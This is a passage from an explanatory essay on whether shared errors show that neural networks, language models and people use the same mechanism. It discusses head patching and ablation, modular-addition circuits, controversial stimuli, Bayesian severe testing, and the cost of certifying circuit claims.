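Studdiford and Lupyan then looked inside the models. A language model like Gemma processes text in layers, and each layer contains several attention heads, which carry information from earlier words to later ones.

A researcher can find out what a head responds to by patching it, which means running the model on one version of a problem but replacing the head's output with its output from another version. Suppose the model scores the right answer 3 points above the wrong one when the problem is about a painting. If patching in a head's output from a problem about a mountain reduces this lead to 1 point, the head's output depends on whether the object is a painting or a mountain.

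To find heads sensitive to irrelevant content, they made substitutions that leave the correct answer the same, such as changing the painting to a mountain. They also made substitutions that change the correct answer, such as "north" to "south", to find heads sensitive to the problem's abstract structure. They made three substitutions of each kind for every problem and ranked the heads by the difference between the two effects. To save computation, they estimated the effects from each head's direct contribution to the answer scores, which leaves out its influence on later parts of the model.

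Ablation, which is simpler than patching, tests whether a result depends on a head. The researcher sets the head's output to zero throughout the text and runs the model again. Patching instead shows what information the head passes on.

When Studdiford and Lupyan removed the most content-sensitive heads from Gemma, the correlation between its answer scores and people's accuracy fell quickly. Removing the same number of structure-sensitive heads had much less effect, less even than removing heads at random. They found the same pattern on average across 15 models. Gemma has heads that track abstract structure, but its resemblance to people depends more on heads that respond to details that shouldn't matter.

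This result partly follows from how the heads were chosen. If two problems differ only in an irrelevant word, such as "coffee" or "stew", the model can answer them differently only if some part of it responds to that word. People answer them differently too, so removing such parts is likely to make the model's answers less like people's.

Removing the content-sensitive heads may also have reduced the resemblance partly by damaging the model in general. These heads tended to be in earlier layers, where removing one can disrupt all the later layers, and removing them lowered the model's accuracy more than removing random heads did. A stricter control would remove random heads from the same layers.

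We know even less about the mechanism in people. Studdiford and Lupyan acknowledge that they can't probe people's mental representations directly, but they still conclude that people's everyday reasoning relies heavily on pattern matching. To reach that conclusion, they assume that two systems with similar errors produce them in similar ways, which is what we are trying to test. As with the bat-and-ball puzzle, Gemma could have learned people's assumptions about stew and stoves from text they wrote. The resemblance remained after Studdiford and Lupyan controlled for how common the three-word sequences in each problem were and how predictable a small language model found the text, but these are crude measures of what a large model can learn from text.

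### Two networks with identical behaviour

When both systems are artificial, researchers can look inside them. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The price of knowing how a network computes*, built two tiny networks that behave identically but work differently. Each has four units that are either on or off. The researcher sets unit 1 as the input and reads the output two steps later.

The first network is recurrent, meaning that its units feed back into each other. At each step, a unit turns on if an odd number of the other three are on. After one step, units 2, 3 and 4 each depend on the input and on two of the other starting values. At the second step, unit 1 combines these three results. The input has gone into all three, while each of the other starting values has gone into only two and cancels out. Without noise, the output would therefore equal the input.

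The second network is a chain. Unit 2 copies unit 1, and unit 3 then copies unit 2 and gives the output.

Every unit sometimes makes a mistake. A unit that is right with probability p has fidelity 2p − 1, which is 1 for a perfect unit and 0 for a coin toss. In both networks, the fidelity of the output is the product of the fidelities of the units that lead to it. The recurrent network's four units are right 78, 80, 83 and 85 percent of the time, and the chain's two copying steps are each right 69.7 percent of the time.

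Recurrent network: 0.56 × 0.60 × 0.66 × 0.70 ≈ 0.155

Chain: 0.394 × 0.394 ≈ 0.155

The output therefore matches the input about 57.8 percent of the time in both networks, whatever the starting values of the other units, so no number of trials of this kind can distinguish the two networks.

Comparing the errors of the recurrent network and the chain wouldn't help either. Every error is a random slip, so κ would be about zero between them, just as it would be between two copies of the recurrent network.

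Recording a single unit other than the input and output is enough to distinguish a recurrent network from its feed-forward twin. After about 17 trials, the evidence favours the correct network by 20 to 1 on average. The two networks may also behave differently if the researcher changes the delay, which is the number of steps before the output is read. He and colleagues prove that every recurrent network has a feed-forward twin that matches it at any one chosen delay, but they don't prove that a single twin matches it at every delay.

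### Different circuits at similar accuracy

He and colleagues also studied networks that nobody had designed to match. Pythia-160m is a small language model whose developers released ten training runs that differ only in their random seeds, which determine the starting weights and the order of the training data. One task was to continue sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the answer is the name that appears only once.

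The researchers paired each sentence with another in which Mary was the repeated name and John the answer. They then patched a set of heads, replacing the heads' outputs at the last word with those from the other sentence. If the model switched to the other sentence's answer, that set of heads was carrying the answer. For each run, they looked for the smallest set that switched the answer in more than 90 percent of sentence pairs.

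All ten runs were between 91 and 99 percent accurate. One head was enough in two runs, two heads in four runs, and three heads in three runs. In the last run, the smallest set found had five heads. The exact numbers depend on the 90 percent threshold, since a head that works on 89 percent of pairs doesn't count as enough. But some differences are far too large for the threshold to explain. The best single head carried the answer on 99.4 percent of pairs in one run and 23.6 percent in another.

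The circuits also kept changing during training. In one run, accuracy stayed between 94 and 100 percent from step 20,000 to the end, while the best single head's share fell from a peak of 93 percent to 29 percent.

This doesn't show that two models can make the same errors with different circuits, because He and colleagues compare the runs' accuracy in their main text and methods, not which sentences each run gets wrong. Comparing errors would also have revealed little. Between a run that is 91 percent accurate and one that is 99 percent accurate, κ can't exceed 0.19. The paper's example runs, with one head and five heads, were 99 and 97 percent accurate, which allows a κ of up to 0.49, but they would have made only about 10 and 30 errors on 1,000 sentences.

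van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, did compare individual answers from the same ten runs, but on other tasks, such as multiple-choice science questions. They calculated κ for the chosen options themselves, and it settled at about 0.5 for Pythia models of several sizes. So even models that differ only in their random seeds can disagree fairly often. Agreement was highest, at about 0.7, very early in training, when the models were only beginning to do better than guessing. Language models rely heavily on word frequencies at that stage, so the early peak may reflect a crude strategy that all the runs shared.

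The ten Pythia runs may all use the same strategy through different mechanisms. They could all find the name that appears once and copy it, with one head doing the copying in some runs and several heads doing it in others.

Recurrent neural networks vary in similar ways. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) reports that networks with identical training settings learned qualitatively different solutions to the same task. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) also found networks that had different internal structures but the same relationship between inputs and outputs.

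### Clocks and pizzas

The best-known case of two algorithms producing the same answers is modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. Five hours after ten o'clock is three o'clock, because 10 + 5 = 15 and 15 − 12 = 3. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small networks to do this kind of addition on a "clock" with 59 hours.

The networks analysed most closely represent each number as a point on a circle. Some then use the "clock" algorithm, which adds the two numbers' angles and gets the answer from the total. Others use the "pizza" algorithm, which finds the midpoint between the two numbers' points. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through the centre, so the network only has to identify that line.

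The pizza algorithm has trouble with numbers on opposite sides of the circle. On a clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, as is the midpoint of 2 and 8, even though the two pairs have different sums. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but some pairs come close.

The formulas show the same weakness. Let a and b be the inputs, c a possible answer, and w a constant that sets how the numbers are spaced around the circle. The two algorithms give c these scores:

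clock score = cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza score = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

For the correct answer, the clock score and the second cosine in the pizza score are both 1. The pizza score is then |cos(w(a − b)/2)|, which is close to zero when a and b are nearly opposite on the circle. A network can avoid errors by using several circles with different spacings, because numbers that are opposite on one circle usually aren't opposite on another.

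| Evidence | Pizza network | Clock network | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 100% | 100% | Answers |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 | Scores for the correct answers |
| Accuracy with three circles kept | 91.4% | 100% | Internal changes |

Distance irrelevance measures how much the correct answer's score varies among pairs of inputs the same distance apart, relative to how much it varies overall. A low value means the score depends mostly on the distance between the inputs, as expected if the model uses the pizza algorithm.

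Neither network made any errors, so someone who saw only their final answers couldn't tell them apart. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in the pizza network, its accuracy fell to zero at certain distances between the inputs, while the clock network's accuracy didn't depend on the distance. As with the interrupted sorting programs, the restricted networks' errors revealed the algorithm, but restricting the networks required changing their internals.

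Whether clocks and pizzas count as different strategies is debatable. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes both as versions of one procedure, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem lets us identify any whole number from 0 to 14, for example, by its remainders after division by 3 and by 5. Similarly, each group of neurons in these networks favours a set of roughly evenly spaced answers, and only the correct answer belongs to every set. At this level of detail, the clock and pizza networks share a strategy but carry it out differently.

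### The same rule from different parts

Error patterns were more informative in an experiment with brackets. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to classify strings of brackets as valid or invalid. A model could classify all the training data correctly by checking only that each string had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, or by also checking that the brackets were properly nested.

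All the models were at least 99 percent accurate on ordinary strings. The researchers tested them on 1,000 strings like ")(", which have as many opening as closing brackets, but in the wrong order. The models' answers fell into distinct clusters. One group accepted nearly all of these strings, consistent with the counting rule, and another rejected most of them, consistent with the nesting rule. A third, smaller group judged them by the first bracket alone. These models can't have used that rule on ordinary strings, because it would have misclassified half of the invalid ones. Two models can therefore make the same errors on unusual inputs because they share a rule that neither uses on ordinary ones.

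The models' internals partly matched these clusters. Some models had attention heads that distinguished the points in a string where there had been more closing brackets than opening ones. Models with such heads usually followed the nesting rule, so Li, Kaufmann and colleagues could use a model's internal activity on ordinary strings to predict how it would treat the unusual ones.

However, not all the heads associated with the nesting rule helped to carry it out. The researchers ablated the heads by making every one spread its attention evenly over the string. Models whose heads had consistently picked out the misplaced brackets became worse at following the rule, while models whose heads had picked out different things depending on how the string ended became better at it. The researchers could tell from a model's answers which rule it followed, but not which parts of the model carried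 out that rule.

On ordinary strings, the same ablation lowered accuracy by only 0.6 percent on average, and its effects on ordinary and unusual strings were weakly correlated (0.24). A head that seems unimportant on one set of inputs may matter a lot on another, so the results for Gemma may not hold beyond the kinds of problems that Studdiford and Lupyan used.

### Do internal signals share the same errors?

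Gorbett and colleagues asked whether language models that accept the same false claims also represent those claims as true internally. They trained probes, which are simple classifiers that take a model's internal activity as input, to distinguish true claims from false ones. They then compared pairs of models drawn from a set of 15 on five datasets.

To allow for a shared bias towards answering "yes", the researchers adjusted each model's threshold so that the model accepted as many claims as its probe did. The average correlation between two models' errors was then 0.25, and between their probes' errors it was 0.28 (interval for the difference: −0.03 to 0.10). With a second type of probe, the correlation was 0.12 higher than for the models' outputs (interval: 0.04 to 0.19), partly because the researchers had trained both probes in a pair on the same claims.

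The probes' errors were no less correlated than the outputs' errors. They should have been less correlated if the models' internal signals were independent and shared errors arose only when the models turned those signals into answers, so the shared errors seem to arise earlier. The probes accepted the same false claims less often than the outputs did (9.1 percent of false claims, compared with 13.3 percent), but almost all of this difference came from the probes' greater accuracy.

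This does not yet show a shared mechanism. A probe finds information that a researcher can extract from a model, but the model may not use that information. The researchers also trained the probes on labelled claims, while the models answered without such training, so the two are not fully comparable. And the two averages don't show whether the pairs of models with the most similar outputs also have the most similar probes. The averages could match even if output similarity and probe similarity were unrelated across pairs.

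### How closely do errors track the internals?

Xu, Bikakis and colleagues tested many pairs of image and video networks to see whether pairs with more similar errors also had more similar internals. The correlations were generally strong within a single dataset. They were weaker when the researchers pooled datasets, so a κ from one set of images isn't a reliable guide to internal similarity on another.

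Two of the three internal measures compare how much confidence the networks assign to each possible answer. The networks' answers come directly from these confidences, so a relationship between these measures and shared errors isn't surprising. The third measure, centered kernel alignment, is a better test because it compares how two networks' internal activity arranges the same inputs, such as which images they treat as similar. On one set of difficult photographs, it clearly separated a network called Inception from the other convolutional networks, while κ separated it less clearly.

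Even a close match on this measure wouldn't establish a shared algorithm, because clock and pizza networks can both arrange numbers in circles and then compute with them differently.

Comparing outputs can also miss differences that don't show up on the chosen inputs. Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, trained a network to label any image with a small black diamond on it as a 9. Comparing outputs on clean images did not reveal the change, but a measure calculated from the network's weights did. That measure compares what two networks do across all possible inputs, so it can detect different decision rules but not different mechanisms behind the same rule. It also works only for networks with a special design.

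Agreement in behaviour has been a better guide to models' decision rules than to their mechanisms. In the bracket experiment, answers to the unusual strings separated the counting rule from the nesting rule, but models that followed the nesting rule relied on different heads. Xu, Bikakis and colleagues linked agreement in behaviour to internal similarity, though at a coarser level than individual steps or parts. The Pythia and modular-addition networks barely test the question, because they made few or no errors. In the study of everyday reasoning, we can't examine the human mechanism.

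We also can't estimate from these cases how often shared errors go with a shared mechanism. He and colleagues built their matched pair to show that behaviour can be uninformative, and researchers are more likely to write about two networks that reach the same answers by different algorithms than about two that use the same one. A fairer test would use models that nobody had chosen for this reason, such as the ten Pythia runs, which form 45 pairs. A researcher could make the sentences hard enough to produce plenty of errors, calculate κ for each pair, and check whether pairs with higher κ have more similar circuits. Counting attention heads would be too crude, because two runs could each use two heads in different ways.

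## Which tests make shared errors count as evidence?

A model that makes the same errors as a reference system does not necessarily use the intended strategy, because another strategy could cause the same errors. The following argument is therefore invalid: if the model uses the intended strategy, it will make these errors; it does make them; therefore it uses the intended strategy. Logicians call this mistake affirming the consequent. Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, argue that research comparing neural networks with human brains and behaviour is often prone to it.

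Two clocks can look identical and show the same time even though one runs on clockwork and the other is digital. If the same behaviour proved the same mechanism, we could conclude that the digital clock needs winding. Very different mechanisms can do the same job, which philosophers call multiple realizability.

Guest and Martin also think that researchers apply the argument selectively. Researchers conclude that a network works as people do when its answers match people's. But when it mistakes a slightly altered photograph of a panda for a gibbon, they rarely conclude that it works differently, and instead suggest changing the network or its training.

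Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues made a similar complaint in 2023 about studies that compare vision models with people. They want researchers to adopt Mayo's standard of severe testing, as she recounts in *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (2026). By this standard, a result is poor evidence for a claim if the test had little chance of exposing the claim as false. In one experiment she describes, people and a network learned categories that depended on how an object's parts were arranged, such as which part was on top. The network seemed to do as well as people until the researchers rearranged the parts. People then changed their answers, but the network didn't, because it had learned the parts and ignored their arrangement.

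### Comparing the rival explanations

An observation can be evidence without being proof. *Is Polya’s Fundamental Principle Fundamentally Flawed?* gives the example of Socrates, who is always in a foul mood when he gets up early. We can't deduce from his foul mood today that he got up early, because he may also be in one on other days. But most everyday reasoning is learning from experience, not deduction. If Socrates is usually cheerful after getting up late, his foul mood today makes it more likely that he got up early, but if he is always in a foul mood, it is no evidence of when he got up.

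Shared errors work in the same way. What matters is how much more likely they are if the model uses the intended strategy than if it uses a rival one. With two candidates, Bayes' rule gives

new odds = old odds × P(result if intended strategy) / P(result if shortcut).

Suppose we think a model is equally likely to use the intended strategy or a shortcut, and then find that it shares many errors with the reference system. If the probability of this result is 0.8 under the intended strategy and 0.6 under the shortcut, the odds become 0.8 to 0.6, and our confidence in the intended strategy rises from 50 to only 57 percent. If we had used diagnostic inputs, on which the two strategies lead to different answers, the probability under the shortcut might have been 0.05. Our confidence would then have risen to 94 percent.

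| Inputs | P(result if intended) | P(result if shortcut) | Confidence, starting from 50% | Confidence, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.8 | 0.6 | 57% | 13% |
| Diagnostic | 0.8 | 0.05 | 94% | 64% |

In both rows, the result is equally likely if the model uses the intended strategy. The diagnostic inputs give better evidence only because the result is unlikely if the model uses the shortcut. This also makes the test severe, since a model using the shortcut would pass it only 5 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for the first test.

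The last column shows that the conclusion also depends on the starting odds. If shortcuts are much easier to learn than the intended strategy, starting at even odds favors the intended strategy too much, and a single good result may leave a lot of doubt.

These calculations assume that the model uses one of the two strategies. In the toy experiment with stars and moons, a researcher who considered only shape and position would have concluded that a network used shape if it still gave the right answers after the shapes moved. But a network that counted white pixels would also have given the right answers.

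Suppose we give the intended strategy and the known shortcut a 40 percent chance each, and leave 20 percent for a rival that nobody has listed. If the result also has a probability of 0.8 under the unlisted rival, our confidence in the intended strategy rises to 64 percent, not 94. However many times the model passes the test with similar inputs, our confidence can't exceed 67 percent, because the test doesn't separate the intended strategy from the unlisted rival. Guest and Martin make the related point that inference to the best explanation works only if we have some good explanations to choose from.

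Rushing (2024), in *AI Safety Collides with the Overattribution Bias*, describes some scientists' stricter proposal that behaviour is no evidence of a cognitive ability unless some theoretical feature justifies the inference. This seems too strict. If a behaviour is more likely with the ability than without it, it is some evidence for the ability, though theory can help us judge how much.

### Designing the test

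In a good test, the researcher looks for a result that is likely under the intended strategy and unlikely under every plausible rival. For example, suppose the intended strategy for subtraction is the method many children learn at school, which is to work column by column and borrow from the tens when necessary. The most common slip with this method is forgetting to reduce the tens after borrowing. Two rival strategies are taking the smaller digit from the larger in every column and rounding both numbers to the nearest ten before subtracting.

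| Procedure | 58 − 32 | 52 − 38 |
|---|---|---|
| Borrowing, done correctly | 26 | 14 |
| Borrowing, but forgetting to reduce the tens | 26 | 24 |
| Smaller digit from larger | 26 | 26 |
| Rounding | 30 | 10 |

The researcher first lists the rival explanations, which depend on the system under study. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) discusses tests of whether someone understands that another person has a false belief. In 2023, one researcher found that GPT-3 did about as well on these tests as nine-year-old children, but another found that small changes to the stories made language models do much worse. Memorising similar stories is a serious rival explanation for a model trained on much of the internet, but less so for a child. A score that is good evidence of understanding in a child can therefore be poor evidence of it in a model.

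Next, the researcher builds or trains a separate system for each strategy. This is easy for subtraction, because a short program can carry out each procedure. For image recognition, the researcher might use a BagNet, which can't use the overall arrangement of an object's parts, or train networks on pictures in which only one cue is reliable. The model under study can remain a black box.

The researcher can also use these systems to estimate the probabilities. Suppose the researcher trains 20 networks to use the shortcut, and none produces the result that the intended strategy predicts. The probability of that result under the shortcut is probably small, but it could still be as high as 14 percent at the 95 percent confidence level. If we use 0.14 instead of 0.05, observing the result would raise our confidence in the intended strategy from 50 to 85 percent.

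The researcher then looks for inputs on which the systems disagree. For example, 52 − 38 distinguishes borrowing from subtracting the smaller digit from the larger in each column. Adding more problems like 58 − 32 doesn't help, because both strategies give the same answer.

Researchers should ideally predict the particular wrong answers as well as which inputs will cause errors. Suppose one program forgets to reduce the tens on 30 percent of the borrowing problems, and another takes the smaller digit from the larger on the same 30 percent. Their κ is 1, but the first answers 24 to 52 − 38 and the second answers 26. Researchers should write down these predictions before testing the model, since almost any set of errors is easy to explain afterwards.

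Even when a model and a person give the same wrong answer, the match is informative only if rival strategies would be unlikely to produce that answer. Xu and colleagues found that under moderate distortion, several vision models agreed with people on the particular wrong answer almost as much as people agreed with each other, although κ was lower between models and people than between people. One possible reason is that a blurred picture of one animal can look like another animal to almost any system.

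The systems that represent the rival strategies should all be about as accurate as the model. Otherwise, the model may seem to resemble one of them just because their accuracies are similar. The researcher can adjust the accuracies by having a program make errors more often or by adding noise to a network's input.

To remove the influence of item difficulty, the researcher can include some inputs that are hard only for the intended strategy and others that are hard only for the rival. With the networks of Li and colleagues, for example, these could be brain coral, which the texture-trained network recognised well, and obelisks, which suited the shape-trained one. If a model failed on the coral and recognised the obelisks, general difficulty wouldn't explain why it sided with the shape-trained network. (Wrong labels, shared training data and the other common causes still need their own checks.)

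Finally, the inputs should be unfamiliar to the model. In a comment on Mayo's post, Bowers discusses Centaur, a language model that predicts people's choices in experiments. Centaur predicted people better than specialised cognitive models in 159 of 160 experiments, but the test data were held back from the same experiments it was trained on. When Bowers and colleagues changed the material in a memory test, Centaur could often recall 256 digits, while people manage about seven. An editor at *Nature*, which had published Centaur, rejected their commentary partly on the grounds that nobody should expect the model to reproduce human behaviour in extreme situations. That may be a fair defence of Centaur as a tool for prediction, but the result still shows that Centaur doesn't share the limits of human short-term memory.

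A researcher who combines many inputs has to check that they provide separate evidence. If each of ten errors is 1.5 times as likely under the intended strategy as under the alternative, and the errors are independent once we know the strategy, together they multiply the odds in favor of the intended strategy by about 58. If the ten inputs are rewordings of one question, the errors may multiply the odds by little more than 1.5.

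### Images designed to make models disagree

Ordinary test images rarely make accurate models disagree. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, therefore had a computer create images for this purpose. It started with random noise and changed the pixels until one network saw a 7 and another saw a 3. For networks A and B, the image's score was the smallest of four numbers:

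P_A(7), 1 − P_A(3), P_B(3), 1 − P_B(7).

P_A(7) is the probability A assigns to a 7 being present, and the other terms are defined the same way. The score is high only if A assigns a high probability to a 7 and a low probability to a 3, while B does the reverse. The researchers kept images with scores of at least 0.75.

They made 720 such images for nine networks that recognise handwritten digits, and thirty people rated how likely each image was to contain each digit. Each image compared two networks that disagreed about which digit it showed, so every answer counted against at least one of them. Many images counted against both. When both networks had learned only to assign labels, the image often looked like meaningless noise to people, although each network detected a digit in it.

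The network that best predicted people's answers had learned what each digit typically looks like, and chose the digit that best accounted for the image. But on 100 ordinary handwritten digits, it predicted people's answers less well than the networks that had learned only to assign labels, so a researcher who tested only ordinary digits would have chosen a different network as the best.

In a second experiment, with seven networks and small colour photographs, the network that best predicted people's answers had learned both to label images and to tell how typical they were. On the designed images alone, however, its lead over networks trained to resist small, misleading changes to images was not significant. No network in either experiment predicted a person's answers as well as the average of other people's answers did, so probably none of them, including the best one, processed the images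 as people do.

In these experiments, people are the black box and the networks are the rival explanations. To study a black-box model using only its answers, a researcher could build one network that uses the intended strategy and others that use rival strategies, create images on which the networks disagree, and see which network's answers the model gives.

The method has since worked with larger networks. *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives* (2026) used it to choose sets of faces for which six models made clearly different predictions about which faces look alike. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) applied it to four of the best networks trained to resist misleading changes. The study used an image generator to make pictures with object-like shapes instead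 of noise, and needed only the networks' output probabilities. Sixty people judged 1,008 pictures, choosing between the two categories the networks had given.

Each network agreed with people on between 48.6 and 51.3 percent of the pictures designed for it, while the majority of other participants predicted a person's answer about 86 percent of the time. This comparison makes the networks look worse than they are. Each picture compared two of the four networks, and exactly one of them had to agree with a given person, so the four networks had to average about 50 percent whatever people answered. No network did much better than the others, which is informative because a network that predicted people's choices correctly scored at least 85 percent in a simulation.

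A fairer comparison used 17 other networks that were not involved in creating the pictures. On average, they agreed with people 67.3 percent of the time, while two people agreed with each other 81.3 percent of the time. The gap is real, but much smaller than for the first four networks. Creating images to make a particular network disagree with another will probably exaggerate that network's differences from people.

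### Predicting errors from word probability

It is also possible to predict a model's errors from its training. Language models learn to predict the next word of a text, so McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, expected them to prefer likely word sequences even in tasks where likelihood shouldn't matter. One such task was a cipher that replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet. A program that moves every letter back 13 places will do equally well whatever the message. But a model that is unsure of the letters may fill the gaps with whatever it would expect to read:

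P(message given cipher text) ∝ P(cipher text given message) × P(message).

The last term is the probability of the message before we see the cipher text. If the model knew the cipher perfectly, only one message would fit and this term would make no difference. If the model is unsure, the term favours common phrases.

GPT-4 decoded 51 percent of ordinary sentences correctly, but only 13 percent of unlikely ones, which contained odd words in a scrambled order. The type of task mattered too. GPT-4 sorted 80 percent of word lists correctly into alphabetical order, but only 32 percent into reverse alphabetical order, which people mention far less often online. It did almost equally well at sorting numbers in ascending and descending order (82 and 80 percent), which people mention about equally often, so the difficulty of reversing an order probably doesn't explain the gap for words.

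McCoy and colleagues also predicted particular wrong answers. They replaced one word in an ordinary sentence with an unlikely word of similar spelling, such as "code" for "come" in "if they don't come, so be it," and then encoded the sentence. When decoding it, both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave the original word more often than the correct, unlikely one. Random slips would be a poor explanation, because only one of the 100 ways to change one letter of "code" gives "come."

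These errors show that the models didn't just shift the letters, but not what they did instead. GPT-4's mistakes with the common 13-place cipher were usually close to the right answer, so the letters clearly influenced its answers to some extent. With a rare ten-place cipher, its answers sometimes had nothing to do with the message, and one was the start of Hamlet's "To be or not to be." McCoy and colleagues explicitly don't claim that a language model calculates the two terms in the formula. The formula describes the problem the model has to solve (Marr's computational level), and different algorithms could produce the same preference for likely text.

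In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests with o1-preview, an early model trained to reason step by step. Its accuracy with the 13-place cipher still rose from 47 to 92 percent as the message became more probable. It sorted ordinary word lists about equally well in alphabetical and reverse order, but did worse in reverse order when all the words began with the same letter. Sometimes the amount of reasoning differed even when accuracy barely did. The model formed acronyms from the first or second letters of words almost perfectly, but used far more text for the rarer second-letter version.

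*Strategy-Induct* (2026), which tests a way of writing better instructions for language models, found larger improvements on less common ciphers. Part of the benefit may come from telling the model how to continue from the end of the alphabet back to the beginning. If so, the models weren't reliably following the intended procedure before. However, GPT-4o did worse with the new instructions.

A related test with newer models gave mixed results. *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* (Lee, Ak and colleagues, 2026) tested models on copying text from page images in which some words had scrambled letters, such as "prbolem." A model that relies too much on likely words should "correct" this to "problem." Two traditional text-recognition programs never did so. Among vision-language models, olmOCR-2-7B restored the original word 59 percent of the time, Qwen3.5-4B 27 percent, and Gemini 3 Flash never.

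Lee and colleagues attribute the differences to how strongly each model is biased towards likely text. But they also suggest that models specialised in reading documents have a weaker bias, and olmOCR, one of these models, had the highest rate. Gemini 3 Flash might share the traditional programs' letter-by-letter strategy, or it might use language patterns without letting them override what is on the page. The absence of the predicted error counts against a strategy that simply chooses the most likely word, but it doesn't show which other strategy the model uses.

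### Do harder tasks leave fewer strategies?

The philosopher Rosa Cao and the neuroscientist Daniel Yamins argue that success itself can be evidence of a shared strategy if the task is hard enough. They call this the contravariance principle. There are fewer ways to do a hard task than an easy one, so two systems that both do a hard task well are more likely to do it the same way.

In the stars and moons example, a network can't tell the shapes apart by position if they can appear anywhere. If they can also be any size, it can't tell them apart by counting white pixels either, which leaves shape. In terms of Bayes' rule, each change makes success less likely under one of the rival strategies.

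Networks can learn an easy task by more than one strategy. Kodner, Payne and Heinz (2023), in *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century*, cite an experiment in which several kinds of network learned from a small set of examples that fitted both a rule based on nested structure and a rule based on linear order. Some kinds apparently learned the nested-structure rule and others the linear-order rule.

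The main objection to Cao and Yamins's argument is multiple realizability, the possibility that even a hard task has more than one solution. Suppose a program has to sort a million numbers in a few seconds. Comparing every pair would take about 500 billion comparisons, too many for an ordinary computer to finish in time. Mergesort needs about 20 million, and Quicksort usually needs a similar number. Both methods repeatedly divide the list into smaller parts, but they do so differently. We may therefore be able to infer from a system's success on a hard task what kind of strategy it uses, but not which one.

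Kodner and colleagues think that we can learn as much about human language from language models as we can about bird flight from aeroplanes. Aeroplanes and birds both get lift from wings, but only birds flap them. The comparison fits the sorting example quite well, because flight is hard enough to require some features but leaves others open.

The argument also assumes that the two systems have similar resources. Kodner and colleagues estimate that children hear at most about ten million words a year, while GPT-3 learned from 300 billion words or pieces of words. At that rate, a child would need 30,000 years to hear as much. A system with so much data may be able to memorise patterns that a child would have to work out from a rule. Recalling 256 digits is extremely hard for a person but not for Centaur, which has the digits in the text it is processing. A task can therefore rule out a shortcut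 only if it is hard for a system that uses that shortcut and has the model's resources. Researchers can check this by building such a system and giving it the task.

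## Can comparing errors replace looking inside the model?

Even a well-designed test can only distinguish between strategies the researcher has thought of. Someone who can look inside the model may find a strategy that nobody listed. But most people who use the strongest models can only send inputs and read answers, so it matters how much they can learn that way.

### What error comparison costs

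Error comparison needs labelled inputs, a suitable reference system and enough errors. It can be used however the systems are built. For example, a person, a convolutional network and a language model can all name the animal in a photograph. The researcher can collect a model's answers through its API, the connection that lets other programs use it.

The answers themselves are cheap. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists Claude Fable 5.2 at $8 per million input tokens (words or pieces of words) and $40 per million output tokens. At 500 tokens per question and 1,000 per answer, a thousand questions would cost $44. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol*, lists the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol at $2 and $10, which would reduce the total to $11. Long reasoning would raise it: if Claude Fable 5.2 used 20,000 output tokens per question,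 the thousand questions would cost about $800.

Labels are often harder to get than the model's answers. If an expert needs five minutes per question, labelling 1,000 questions takes 83 hours. Accurate models require more labels, because a model that is right 99 percent of the time makes only about ten errors on 1,000 questions. To collect 100 errors, the researcher needs about 10,000 questions and more than 800 hours of the expert's time. If the reference is a group of people, they also have to answer the questions. The researcher can reuse the labels and people's answers with later models, unless those models have trained on them.

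### What it costs to certify a claim about a circuit

Looking inside a model also takes many trials. He and colleagues calculated how many are needed for claims such as "some set of at most two attention heads carries the answer." As in their study of the Pythia runs, a set carries the answer if patching it switches the model's answer often enough, for example more than 90 percent of the time.

Their method keeps a running score for the claim. In a simplified version, the score starts at 1. After each intervention, the researcher multiplies it by the probability of the outcome if the heads work 95 percent of the time, divided by its probability if they work 90 percent of the time. A success multiplies the score by 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06, and a failure multiplies it by 0.05/0.10, or 0.5. The researcher accepts the claim when the score reaches 20. If the heads work 90 percent of the time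 or less, the score has at most a 5 percent chance of reaching 20, however long the researcher continues. The full method averages many such scores, because the researcher doesn't know the true success rate or which set of heads will work.

The number of interventions depends on how far the true success rate q is from the threshold τ. If α is the accepted risk of a false claim, any method that is sure to confirm a true claim eventually needs an average of at least

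ln(1/α) / D interventions, where D = q·ln(q/τ) + (1 − q)·ln((1 − q)/(1 − τ)).

With a threshold of 90 percent and a risk of 5 percent, heads that work 95 percent of the time need about 180 interventions, while heads that work 91 percent of the time need about 5,200.

He and colleagues tried this on seven open models with between 0.4 and 7.6 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. The models had to complete a sentence with the right name, recall a country's capital and answer multiple-choice questions. For each task, the researchers searched for promising sets of heads and ran a pilot to estimate how well the sets worked. Before the final test, they recorded their claims and how many live interventions they expected to need. They certified 220 of 223 claims, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions for each. The number of interventions fell within the predicted range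 for 89 percent of the certified claims.

The 220 certificates took about 340,000 interventions, but the search and pilot had already taken about eight million, or roughly half a million for each of the 16 combinations of model and task. These earlier interventions each took less compute because they reused stored internal activity, but they still required full access to the model.

Showing that a small circuit is enough takes far fewer interventions than showing that no smaller one is. Ruling out each head on its own took about 1,000 interventions, and ruling out every pair took between 100,000 and 300,000. Three models from one family all recalled capitals with at least 99.9 percent accuracy, but these tests showed that one needed exactly two heads and the other two needed exactly three.

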